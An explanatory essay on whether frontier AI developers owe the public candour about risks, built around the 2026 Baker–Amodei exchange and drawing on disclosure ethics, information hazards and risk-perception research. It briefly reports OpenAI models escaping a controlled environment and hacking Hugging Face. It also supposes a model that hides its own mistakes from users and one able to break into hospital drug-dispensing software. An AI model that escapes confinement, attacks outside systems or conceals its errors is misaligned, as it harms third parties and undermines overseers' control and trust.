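# Do AI developers owe the public the truth about risks, or is public worry a marketing problem?

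## What the dispute is about

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers. Several of their leaders have publicly warned that the technology could do great harm, and some have said it could end human life. The same leaders sell the technology and raise money to build more of it. Risk disclosure, which means telling people outside a company what it knows or believes about the dangers of its systems, is therefore both a commercial and a moral matter for them. The companies disagree about it with each other, their investors and their critics.

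### The exchange of August 2026

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, criticised Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on the podcast *All-In*. As part of his criticism, Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense," according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Another Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, called it "completely false," according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, then argued that serious people had believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

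That complaint about messaging continued after the rumour ended. Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had contributed to an American backlash against AI, especially against data centres. He feared that the backlash would make business harder for AI companies and cause the United States to lose its lead. According to The Indian Express (2026), he thought Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should try "to be a more positive advocate for his own industry."

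Amodei replied on X on August 15. He conceded that AI is unpopular and called this a serious problem, but denied that warnings from him or any other AI leader were the main cause. In the paragraph that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust." He wrote that ordinary people have for decades suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over." He argued that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win them back, because most people already find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, but that "actually curing cancer" would. He granted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their promises, and called this the most accurate criticism of them.

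Amodei also rejected Baker's premise. He wrote that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits," and blamed social media clips for making it look gloomier. He ended by defending candour, in a passage that Ma (2026) quoted in full in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He wrote that honesty "is the right thing on the merits." When people already sense the dangers, he added, honesty is "no worse than" keeping quiet or changing the subject as a way of winning the public's trust, and it may work better.

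David Sacks answered two days later. Sacks co-hosts *All-In* and was the Trump administration's "AI czar"; he now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). He already shared Baker's complaint, and in June Fortune (2026) had reported him blaming AI chief executives for hyping enormous risks without explaining the benefits. He pointed out that Amodei had not personally denied the remark Baker attributed to him. He also repeated a more serious charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily meet and smaller rivals cannot. Sacks wrote that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI," a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues, and that it would handicap the country against China.

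In the first half of his post, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. His example was SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The exemption is a fair answer for start-ups, but it does not show whether a large developer with a big compliance staff would gain an advantage over a rival of similar size.

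Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Amodei's warnings before this exchange and has continued to do so since. In May he told Axios, "Don't listen to CEOs," saying they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (quoted in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). On October 1, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he considers Amodei "deluded." Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his warnings, while pointing to a CEO's vested interest leaves open whether he does. The two criticisms could both be true if his interests have shaped his beliefs, but the charge of fear-based marketing, that a company advertises its product's power by warning of its dangers, is much more serious if the warnings are insincere.

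All four men have something at stake. Amodei was preparing to take Anthropic public, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Baker is a professional investor, LeCun has founded an AI company, and Sacks was defending a policy he had helped run. Opinions did not divide strictly by employer. Fidji Simo of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, wrote that she disagrees with Amodei on most things but that his remark about curing cancer was "spot on."

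### What companies owe and what works

The argument between Baker and Amodei mixes ethics and strategy. The ethical question is what a developer owes to the people its systems may harm. The strategic question is what kind of communication makes the public trust a company, or at least stop opposing it. Baker's complaint is mostly strategic, because it concerns the effects of the warnings and would still apply if every warning were true. Amodei answers both questions in his closing sentence. He claims that honesty is right on the merits, which no opinion poll could refute, and that it is "no worse" for public trust, which is a prediction that evidence could overturn.

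The two answers can lead to different decisions. Suppose a developer finds, a week before a launch, that its new model sometimes conceals its own mistakes from users. Its competitors have never tested for this, and their models probably do the same. If the company publishes the finding, newspapers will write about a deceitful model and some customers will move to a competitor whose product is no safer. If it keeps quiet, nobody is likely to find out, so it has a commercial reason not to publish. But anyone who believes that whoever creates a hazard has a duty to warn the people exposed to it will say that the company should publish.

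The words "no worse" therefore matter a great deal. If Amodei is right about public reactions, cases like this one are rare or short-lived, and a developer loses little by being honest. Otherwise, a developer loses a lot by being honest, and the public can count on honesty only from companies that are willing to accept the loss or that the law compels.

The ethical question still depends partly on the strategic one. A person who judges acts by their consequences will want to know whether warnings lead to bad laws or delay useful medicines before deciding what a company should say. Baker's worry about American leadership is partly a moral argument of this sort. Even a strict believer in disclosure would make an exception for information hazards, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm, such as working instructions for a weapon.

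### Four things a company can disclose

"Telling the public about the risks" can mean publishing test results, reporting incidents, making forecasts or stating what the company's leaders believe about catastrophe. Outsiders can check some of these much more thoroughly than others.

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. They publish some of the results in a periodic risk report or in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, failures and safeguards. Before release, the company is often the only party that has run the tests, so a result it withholds may never become public. Zvi (2026), a sceptical reader, praised Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that it contained a lot of new information, "some of it rather alarming," that the company "did not have to disclose." His praise was conditional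 on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of a company's own report can seldom verify.

Incidents are things that have already gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn reported that in August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and described new controls for monitoring and confining its models. When an incident has a victim outside the company, the victim can give its own account and contradict the company's.

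A company does not own the evidence behind a forecast about jobs, and an economist may well know more about the subject than the head of an AI laboratory. Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. LeCun replied on X that "Dario is wrong" and knows "absolutely nothing" about what technological revolutions do to labour, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*. He has also called such warnings from chief executives "extremely destructive" and said that they are making high-school students depressed, according to Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. An honest forecast states what the forecaster expects, how confident they are and why, but it can still be wrong. Amodei later toned his down and called AI a multiplier of output. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his message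 in a similar way, and Ma observed that both men's companies were heading for stock-market listings at the time. The timing invites suspicion, but they would also have changed their messages if they had learned something new.

Beliefs about catastrophe are the hardest to test because there is no record of past cases to compare with a stated chance of human extinction. Outsiders can only ask whether company leaders say the same thing in private as in public, and whether they act as though they believe it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that people working on AI "earnestly" believe that it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected replies from current employees who agreed with him, and asked what had taken them so long. Their belief may be mistaken, but the public can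 learn that people in the industry hold it only if those people say so.

Baker's criticism of "messaging" applies mainly to forecasts and beliefs about catastrophe, where tone and emphasis matter most. A company could follow his advice and talk mainly about medicine while still publishing every failed test and incident. Another could talk about extinction every week and withhold its test results. Calling either company "open" or "secretive" would be misleading without specifying what it is open or secretive about.

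### Trust and candour

Trust in a company is different from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. Polls support Amodei's claim of a "crisis of trust" at least as a description of how people feel. Fortune (2026) reported a Quinnipiac survey in which more than three-quarters of Americans said that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, Benedict Collins replied that AI has a crisis of trust "because it can't be trusted." More trust is an improvement only where the company has earned it. If Collins is right, a campaign that raised trust would leave the public worse informed than before.

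The distinction also limits what "actually curing cancer" could prove. A cure would show that the technology is useful and that the company kept one of its promises, but a company can make an excellent drug and still hide what it knows about the dangers of another product.

Candour means volunteering unwelcome information as well as not lying. A developer that answers every question truthfully but never mentions a failed test that nobody asked about has not been candid. Reassurance is communication meant to lower worry, whether or not the worry is justified. It can be honest, as when a company denies a false rumour. A developer can be both candid and reassuring, for example by reporting a fault and then explaining why it considers the remaining risk low. The two conflict when the unwelcome information would keep people worried.

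Amodei does not defend every kind of warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January, Amodei (2026) complained that sensational voices had earlier dominated the discussion of AI risk, using language that recalled religion or science fiction, and had made a backlash inevitable. He meant a backlash against talk of risk, whereas Baker means one against AI itself. But the two men agree that the manner of a warning matters. They disagree about whether an accurate, sober warning still does the industry more harm than good.

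### The statement of 2023

AI developers have jointly warned the public of extinction since May 2023, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement with hundreds of other researchers and executives. They declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority," and put that danger in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. Altman had said similar things alone. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalled his remark at a 2015 conference, possibly a joke, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and his 2023 description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us." The joint statement carried more weight because the heads of three competing laboratories signed it.

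The signatories also disclosed very little. They stated a belief and a priority, but they reported no test or incident, gave no date or probability, and did not promise to do anything differently. Readers could take the statement as a confession, a plea for regulation or a boast, and people have read the industry's warnings in all three ways since.

There are four positions in the dispute. Amodei says developers owe the public frankness about the dangers they know of or believe in, even when being frank hurts the developers. Baker argues that careless, one-sided messaging has caused much of the public's worry and that the industry should respond with better communication. LeCun suspects that the warnings are a way of advertising the product's power, and Sacks extends this suspicion to the lobbying for regulation. Critics such as Coxon and the computer scientist David Krueger think telling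 people about the danger is not enough while the companies keep building the technology. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Krueger called for an indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

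## The view that developers have a duty to disclose risks

When Amodei called honesty right "on the merits," he was making a moral claim, and it needs a moral argument. The main argument for it concerns who creates a danger, who knows about it and who has to live with it. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers know things about the hazards of their systems that other people cannot find out.
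2. Those other people bear the risk without having agreed to it.
3. Anyone who imposes a risk on others, and holds information that they need to avoid it, refuse it or prepare for it, owes them that information.
4. Developers therefore owe the public what they know about the hazards, even when telling it costs them sales or goodwill.

The premises hold for only some risks, so the strength of the duty depends on what a company knows and who is in danger.

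### What only the developers know

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely different harms are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they did not expect every company to share it voluntarily.

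The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. A company would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with money an employee had already earned. It would set up an anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets, and it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first, once a proper one existed. The Washington Times (2024) noted that OpenAI already promoted an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports, but the signatories also wanted a route to people outside the company.

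They were asking for employees to have a right to speak, which is different from companies having a duty to speak. They wanted this right because they doubted the companies would carry out that duty. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" as it approached human-level AI, according to Quartz.

The letter's signatories did not publish the information they had in mind, so readers could not judge how alarming it was. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic appears only as one signatory's former employer, so the letter is good evidence about OpenAI in 2024 but weaker evidence about other companies.

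Outside researchers have reached a similar view. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' safety practices, testing and governance as "often highly opaque." *Unmitigated?* (2026) looked at the world's largest companies, most of which do not train frontier models, and found that most did not publicly acknowledge any risk from AI. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a silent company was handling its risks well or not at all.

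The public can't always discover a risk by waiting to see whether anyone comes to harm, because some harms never show up in the statistics. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Five more people fall ill, but nobody can distinguish the increase from chance. As a rule of thumb, he writes, epidemiologists can reliably detect only relative increases of about 10 per cent or more. If a tenth of the population already dies of a disease, a substance could kill another person in every hundred without anyone noticing. Yet most proposed limits for a tolerable risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million.

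An AI product could do harm that its developer is better placed to detect than anyone outside the company. If a chatbot worsened a mental-health crisis for one user in 5,000, no doctor would see enough cases to suspect the chatbot, but a developer with records of millions of conversations might find the pattern.

Once a developer releases a model, academics, security researchers and ordinary users can test it, and some will find faults that the company missed. The claim that developers know more than everyone else is therefore strongest before release, and for information that never leaves the company, such as usage records and the results of failed tests.

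### Whether the public has agreed to the risk

People who use Claude or ChatGPT accept terms of service and get something useful in return, so they have agreed to some of the risk. But if a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's records, the patients never agreed to that risk.

Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm. A prima facie right holds unless something outweighs it. He does not think risk-takers need everyone's actual consent, because that would create what he calls "a society of stalemates," in which any resident could forbid anyone else to drive through the town and any neighbour could forbid a coal fire.

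Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions. One is to count only risks above a threshold as violations of the right. The other is to stop treating the right as absolute and require compensation whenever someone infringes it. The paper finds serious practical difficulties in both and concludes that the problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

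That objection is strong against banning AI development merely because the public never consented, but much weaker against a duty of disclosure. A factory owner who publishes his emissions can keep running the factory, so his neighbours learn about the emissions without gaining a veto. A duty to disclose still needs some threshold of risk, since nobody expects drivers to notify every pedestrian they pass. But the leaders who signed the 2023 statement compared the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so they cannot consistently claim it is too small to disclose. LeCun, who does not share their fear of extinction, could deny that this risk is large enough to require disclosure and still accept that the risks of hacking or fraud are.

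Hansson's solution helps to explain why information matters. The usual rule in risk analysis allows a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Hansson objects that the benefits may go to different people from the risks. A polluting factory can be good for Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear the entire health risk and receive little of the money. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because it would stop nearly all traffic and industry. He settles on a rule between the two, under which someone may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

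Amodei's case for continuing to build relies partly on total benefits. He told CBS in September that a complete ban would mean never getting "the medical cures," and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. Under Hansson's rule for imposing risks, cures are a good reason only if the people who bear the risk also get a fair share of them. Those people cannot judge whether the arrangement works to their advantage unless they know roughly how large the risk is. Hansson did not derive a duty of disclosure from this rule, but the rule would be hard to apply without one.

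### Why holding the information creates a duty

The duty to disclose a risk comes from both knowing about the danger and being responsible for it. Useful knowledge alone does not normally have to be published, so an investor who spots an undervalued company can keep quiet. In a chapter on public disclosure, Brookings (2016) observes that many people have been killed or injured after executives and small groups of experts knew the relevant facts and nobody told those at risk. Most readers will think those executives did something wrong, even if they never lied.

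A sceptic can reply that the public could not use most of what developers know. A schoolteacher who learns that a model failed a test of resistance to misuse cannot fix the model. She can choose another product or vote differently, but doing so gives her little protection from other people who misuse the model.

Disclosure can protect even people who never read it, because it changes how companies behave. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. This is a good reason for disclosure, but it depends on disclosure's effects, so a company could rebut it by showing that some other kind of pressure worked better.

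*Whose Risks Count?* also describes a dispute over who should receive the information. Under financial materiality, a company needs to disclose only what matters to its investors, on the theory that harm to anyone else will eventually reach the company as a fine, a lawsuit or lost revenue. Under impact materiality, it should also disclose risks to the people it affects, even if those risks never cost it money. The moral argument supports impact materiality, and so does *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which recommends that AI companies extend the usual risk reporting to cover risks to society. The theory behind financial materiality fails in cases like Hansson's chemical, where nobody sues because nobody can trace the injury.

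A duty to disclose must also specify how sure a company has to be of a risk before it owes anyone a warning. Hansson points out that science puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a finding, and that this standard is too strict for decisions about danger. He writes that it would not be "morally defensible" to ignore every early sign that falls short of full scientific proof. But if developers announced every odd result, readers would soon stop paying attention. A sensible middle course is to publish suspicions about serious harms and state how weak the evidence is.

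Hansson also points out that experts make mistakes, and that for a layperson the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. This is a reason for developers to publish more than their conclusions. If a developer says only "we tested the model and it is safe," the public cannot judge how far to rely on that conclusion without seeing the methods and results.

On this view, the duty holds even when disclosure costs the company money. Most people would excuse a passer-by for not ruining himself to warn strangers about a gas leak, but they would not so easily excuse the company that caused the leak and sells the gas. *Unmitigated?* reports that companies which disclose AI risks get little credit and may even invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that openness reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both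 may be right, since bad publicity comes at once and a lawsuit may come years later or never. The drawbacks of disclosure make companies more likely to neglect the duty, and some legislators have already turned parts of it into a legal duty to warn.

### Lying, misleading and volunteering

A duty of honesty can be more or less strict. At the least, a company must not lie. A stricter duty also forbids misleading people by leaving things out. The strictest, a duty of candour, requires the company to volunteer unwelcome information.

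Hardly anyone disputes the duty not to lie. The philosopher Sissela Bok gave a well-known defence of it in her book *Lying* (1978), and Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* restates her argument. Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. If people did not generally tell the truth, she argues, nobody could rely on anything they heard or read, and they would have to check even the simplest matters for themselves. Everyone therefore benefits from the practice of telling the truth, including liars, whose lies work only because other people are mostly honest. But liars leave it to others to keep the practice going.

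Bok allows a lie only if a reasonable public, including people with different outlooks and loyalties, would accept the liar's reasons if it knew them. She distrusts the liar's own judgement because people tempted to lie easily persuade themselves that their cause is good. An executive who thinks a false assurance would prevent a panic would need to ask whether the people in danger, on learning the truth, would agree that he had been right to deceive them.

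Misleading by omission is harder to define. Fullinwider describes a doctor who deceives a patient without lying. The doctor has early test results, and they are bad, but he cheerfully tells the patient only that the final results will arrive tomorrow. Cleaveland and Newman (2023), in *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, found a comparable gap in what OpenAI disclosed when it released GPT-4. The company published a 60-page system card that described many risks and admitted that some safeguards were "brittle." Most customers had probably never heard of the card. When they opened ChatGPT, they saw a screen listing three brief limitations, including that the system might "occasionally" produce incorrect information.

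Companies can also leave out risks by deciding not to look for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework a fairly good score, 75 per cent, for reporting its risks to outsiders, but said the company could explain more about how it had chosen those risks and which others it had considered. A company that reports fully on the risks it has chosen may still leave readers thinking there are no others.

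Few people defend misleading by omission, but people disagree about which omissions mislead. Baker wanted Amodei to talk more about the benefits of AI. An executive who does so is not deceiving anyone as long as the company's test results remain easy to find. It is less clear whether this is still true if most people will only ever see the cheerful interview. The duty also applies to good news. According to Ma, Amodei pledged in August not to make empty promises before there were real achievements to report.

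The main dispute is over whether developers must volunteer what they know about risks. Bok herself thought secrecy very different from lying. Lee (2011), in *Bok*, quotes her as saying, "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy* reported that her later book, *Secrets*, treated secrecy as neutral in itself and good or bad according to its purpose. Ballots are secret for a good reason, and a company likewise needs no special excuse for keeping its salaries or product plans to itself.

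Bok's distinction explains why the argument for disclosure needs its premises about risk. If secrecy is normally acceptable, anyone who demands disclosure has to show why this secret is different. Here, that means showing that the company has put other people in danger and is withholding what they need to protect themselves. If that is true, the company has to justify its silence, but it can keep other information secret without wronging anyone.

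Amodei accused his industry of breaking even the least demanding of these duties. In a CBS interview broadcast in September 2026, he said the industry had "lied to people" for too long by denying that AI was risky, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He spoke days after Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."

This is a serious accusation by Bok's definition, because it requires somebody to have said something they believed to be false. Amodei did not name a company, statement or date in the published interview. The claim also fits poorly with the 2023 statement on extinction, which he and two rival chief executives signed. He may have had other technology companies in mind, or used "lied" loosely to mean playing down the risks. The looser charge, of misleading people by omission or emphasis, is easier to believe, but it would also apply to Anthropic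 unless he can show that his company behaved differently.

### A dangerous ability and a general forecast

Suppose that several months before a model's planned release, its developer finds during testing that it can break into software many hospitals use to dispense drugs. Nobody outside the company has access to the model, so nobody else can discover this. The patients have not agreed to the risk. They are already in some danger, because someone could steal the model or it could cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face in July. The software's manufacturer could repair the flaw if it knew, and the hospitals could disconnect the system in the meantime. All three premises hold, so the company has a strong duty to tell someone.

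OpenAI may not have promised to publish results for models that only its own staff use. The version of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* commits the company to publishing results "for major deployments," which does not obviously include internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly use very capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They recommend that companies disclose information about these models' capabilities, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

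The argument applies only weakly to a general opinion that the same company's chief executive might hold about the future, such as a prediction like Amodei's about white-collar jobs. Economists can study that question without the company's help, and a worker who hears the prediction does not learn whether her own job is at risk or when. The executive must not say things he does not believe, but he wrongs nobody by keeping his opinion to himself.

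He might base the opinion on private evidence, such as measurements of how much of the company's own programming its models now do. The duty to disclose applies more strongly to those measurements than to the prediction, because an outsider could examine the measurements and reach a different conclusion.

### Information hazards and who should hear first

The main objection to the scope of the duty is that, in the hospital example, a public announcement would reach criminals as well as hospitals. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes several ways in which true information can do harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous without the details, because knowing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be dangerous, because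 someone who wants to do harm has many methods to search through and can use a warning to narrow the search.

A developer that published the model's working attack on the hospital software would create a data hazard. Even announcing only that the software was vulnerable would attract attackers. The developer should therefore tell the manufacturer first, then the hospitals and the regulator, and the public after the repair. Computer-security researchers commonly follow a similar order.

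If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can't quickly remove the danger with a software update once the pathogen exists. It can still tell the public that the model has this ability, how it tested for it and what safeguards it has added, while leaving out the biological details. Charnock and colleagues discuss how to reduce the risks of disclosure, and they intend their recommendations for both public documents and private reports to authorities. The moral argument for disclosure permits these limits. On this view, developers owe people the information they need to protect themselves, and hardly anyone needs the biological details for that.

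Complete openness can also harm debate inside an organisation. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. After the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seemed to voice less dissent and the quality of debate appeared to fall. Engineers might likewise stop writing down their doubts if they expected to read them in a newspaper. This is a reason to keep internal discussions private, but it would not justify hiding the test results they discuss.

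A company can call any embarrassing information a hazard. Bostrom's own list includes the risks that a competitor learns a firm's secrets and that a disclosure damages its reputation. Both would harm the firm, but neither justifies leaving other people in danger. OpenAI's framework, in the passage quoted by the 2025 evaluation, allowed the company to redact or summarise its disclosures "to protect intellectual property or safety." A reader who sees a redacted paragraph cannot tell which reason applied.

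Bostrom accepts much of this criticism. He writes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders "often have reason for skepticism" when insiders say the public must not look. He also warns that convenient exceptions, even justified ones, can weaken the habit of truthful reporting and make unjustified secrecy easier later.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to accept that some secrets are necessary and to let someone other than the company decide which. US chemical regulation offers a precedent. *The Age of Greed*, a post by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, recounts that in May 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency announced a crackdown on companies' confidentiality claims about chemicals that were the subject of adverse health and safety studies. Companies could still ask for secrecy, but they could no longer expect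 the agency to take their word that it was needed.

The public may never learn about risks that developers disclose only to a regulator. Brookings describes how American authorities collected large amounts of safety information from factories and other businesses, most of which stayed scattered in government files. Christopher Morten explains that federal regulators hesitate to publish a company's secret safety data because doing so may anger the company, discourage others from cooperating and expose the regulator to a lawsuit. But if regulators keep the data secret, people remain unaware of a threat to their safety. A rule that lets developers report to regulators first should also specify when the public will be told and who can extend the delay.

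Amodei told CBS that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access to its models. The evaluators, whom he compared to food inspectors, would verify whether a company was following the safety practices it had committed to. This check is useful but narrower than the one the reply requires, because evaluators could confirm that a company had kept its promises without having any power to publish findings the company wanted to hide. The comparison with food inspectors would be much better if evaluators could publish their findings over the company's objections.

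### Strategic reasons for disclosure

Some people favour disclosure because they expect it to have good results, whatever companies morally owe.

One argument for a duty to disclose is that governments need time. Officials have to write rules, hire specialists and protect public services, and they cannot do much of this in the week after a dangerous model appears. Even people inside the industry have misjudged the pace. Amodei admitted to CBS that he had not fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like. An early, specific warning would give officials a better chance to prepare. But the warning also tells rival companies and hostile governments that a certain ability is possible, which may encourage them to hurry. If a government ignores the warning, the developer has helped its rivals without helping officials prepare.

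Another argument for disclosure is that a company may one day need the public to believe it, perhaps when it says that a model is too dangerous to release or that a frightening rumour is false. People have more reason to believe a reassuring statement from a company that has published bad news about itself before. Tobacco companies, which denied the dangers of smoking for decades, could not expect to be believed in this way. But a developer that predicts a disaster every year will lose credibility when the disasters do not happen, even if it was sincere each time. Companies that want to be believed later should therefore prefer warnings that outsiders can check.

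The last argument is about voters, who will have some influence over which AI proposals become law. CBS reported that proposals in the United States range from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for dangerous models. Hansson thinks the public should make such choices. In lecture slides on the website of KTH, the Swedish university where he worked, he lists as a myth the idea that experts rather than laypeople should make decisions about risk. Detailed results could also persuade voters that a danger is smaller than they had feared, which Baker should welcome.

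Voters can only use information that is specific enough to help them choose. Amodei told CBS that the probability of something bad happening is "very low" if "we build in the right way" and "very high" if "we build in the wrong way." He may be right, but voters also need to know which way the companies are building now, and published tests are better evidence of that than an interview.

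## The view that public worry is a communications problem

Public-relations advisers, investors and some chief executives agree with Gavin Baker that the AI industry talks about itself badly. They complain that AI's leaders talk about danger too much, too confidently, and on subjects they know no more about than anyone else. They think a more proportionate account of the technology would be more accurate as well as better for business, and few of them want developers to lie.

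Rob Walker, a branding columnist, makes this case in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. He asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy attention spans. Apple and Google "led with wonder, not worry," he writes, whereas AI companies seem to be "trying to out-warn each other." He thinks they have good stories to tell, such as early cancer detection and the work on protein structures that won Google DeepMind researchers a Nobel Prize. But around the time OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about their new cybersecurity tools, he got a promotional email suggesting that ChatGPT could write a text to reschedule a meeting.

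Paul Argenti, a Dartmouth professor who specialises in corporate reputation, said in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* that "tech people have never been great communicators." He predicted that the first AI company to understand corporate communication would win.

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most frontier developers and would lose sales if the public turned against AI. *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that he called the "doomer narrative" of respected people "extremely hurtful" and unhelpful to the industry, society and governments. But according to TechSpot, he also admitted that "it's too simplistic" to reject either the hopeful or the fearful view entirely.

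The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen conceded less. On June 6, 2023, shortly after the joint statement on extinction, he published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words on the website of his firm, a16z, against what he called "hysterical fear and paranoia" (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He argued that every important technology since electric lighting has set off a moral panic. He accepted that a panic may begin with "a legitimate concern," but objected that hysteria makes the serious concerns harder to deal with.

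### How people judge risks

The psychological part of the argument rests on research that began in the 1970s. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues wanted to know why the public feared some hazards much more than experts did. They asked groups including students and members of the League of Women Voters to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The participants also rated each hazard on qualities such as how well people understand it, whether they choose to run the risk and whether it could kill many people at once. Slovic reviewed the research in *Perception of risk* (1987) and argued that well-meant policies may fail if officials do not understand how people respond to risk.

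Many of the ratings rose and fell together. For example, people who considered a hazard uncontrollable usually considered it catastrophic too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups such ratings, to reduce the list to two main factors. One is dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible or poorly understood, or when its harm takes a long time to appear.

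Dread was closely related to how risky people thought a hazard was. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. They found X-rays, which also involve radiation, more familiar and much less dreadful.

AI would probably score badly on both factors. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains that people fear a plane crash more than heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time. It adds that a lack of answers makes people afraid of new technologies. An executive who warns that AI could escape human control and kill everyone is describing a hazard that is new, uncontrollable and as catastrophic as possible. Listeners may forget that the executive also called it unlikely.

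Other people then pass the warning on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern. It argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify or weaken the public response to a hazard, and that the scientists and journalists who report the hazard are part of those processes. A company's chief executive should be an especially effective amplifier, because listeners do not expect him to speak against his own product. But even junior staff can reach a large audience. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), one Anthropic employee's warning in September that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X.

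This research makes Baker's account plausible but doesn't show that it is true. Slovic's participants were not rating AI, and amplification theory also allows for the public to worry too little about a serious hazard. Baker's allies also disagree about who amplified the worry. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks blamed "propaganda money," most of it from the effective altruism movement, whose philosophers and wealthy donors prioritize preventing catastrophes. If paid campaigners created the worry, more cheerful statements from Amodei would do less to reduce it.

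### What the backlash costs

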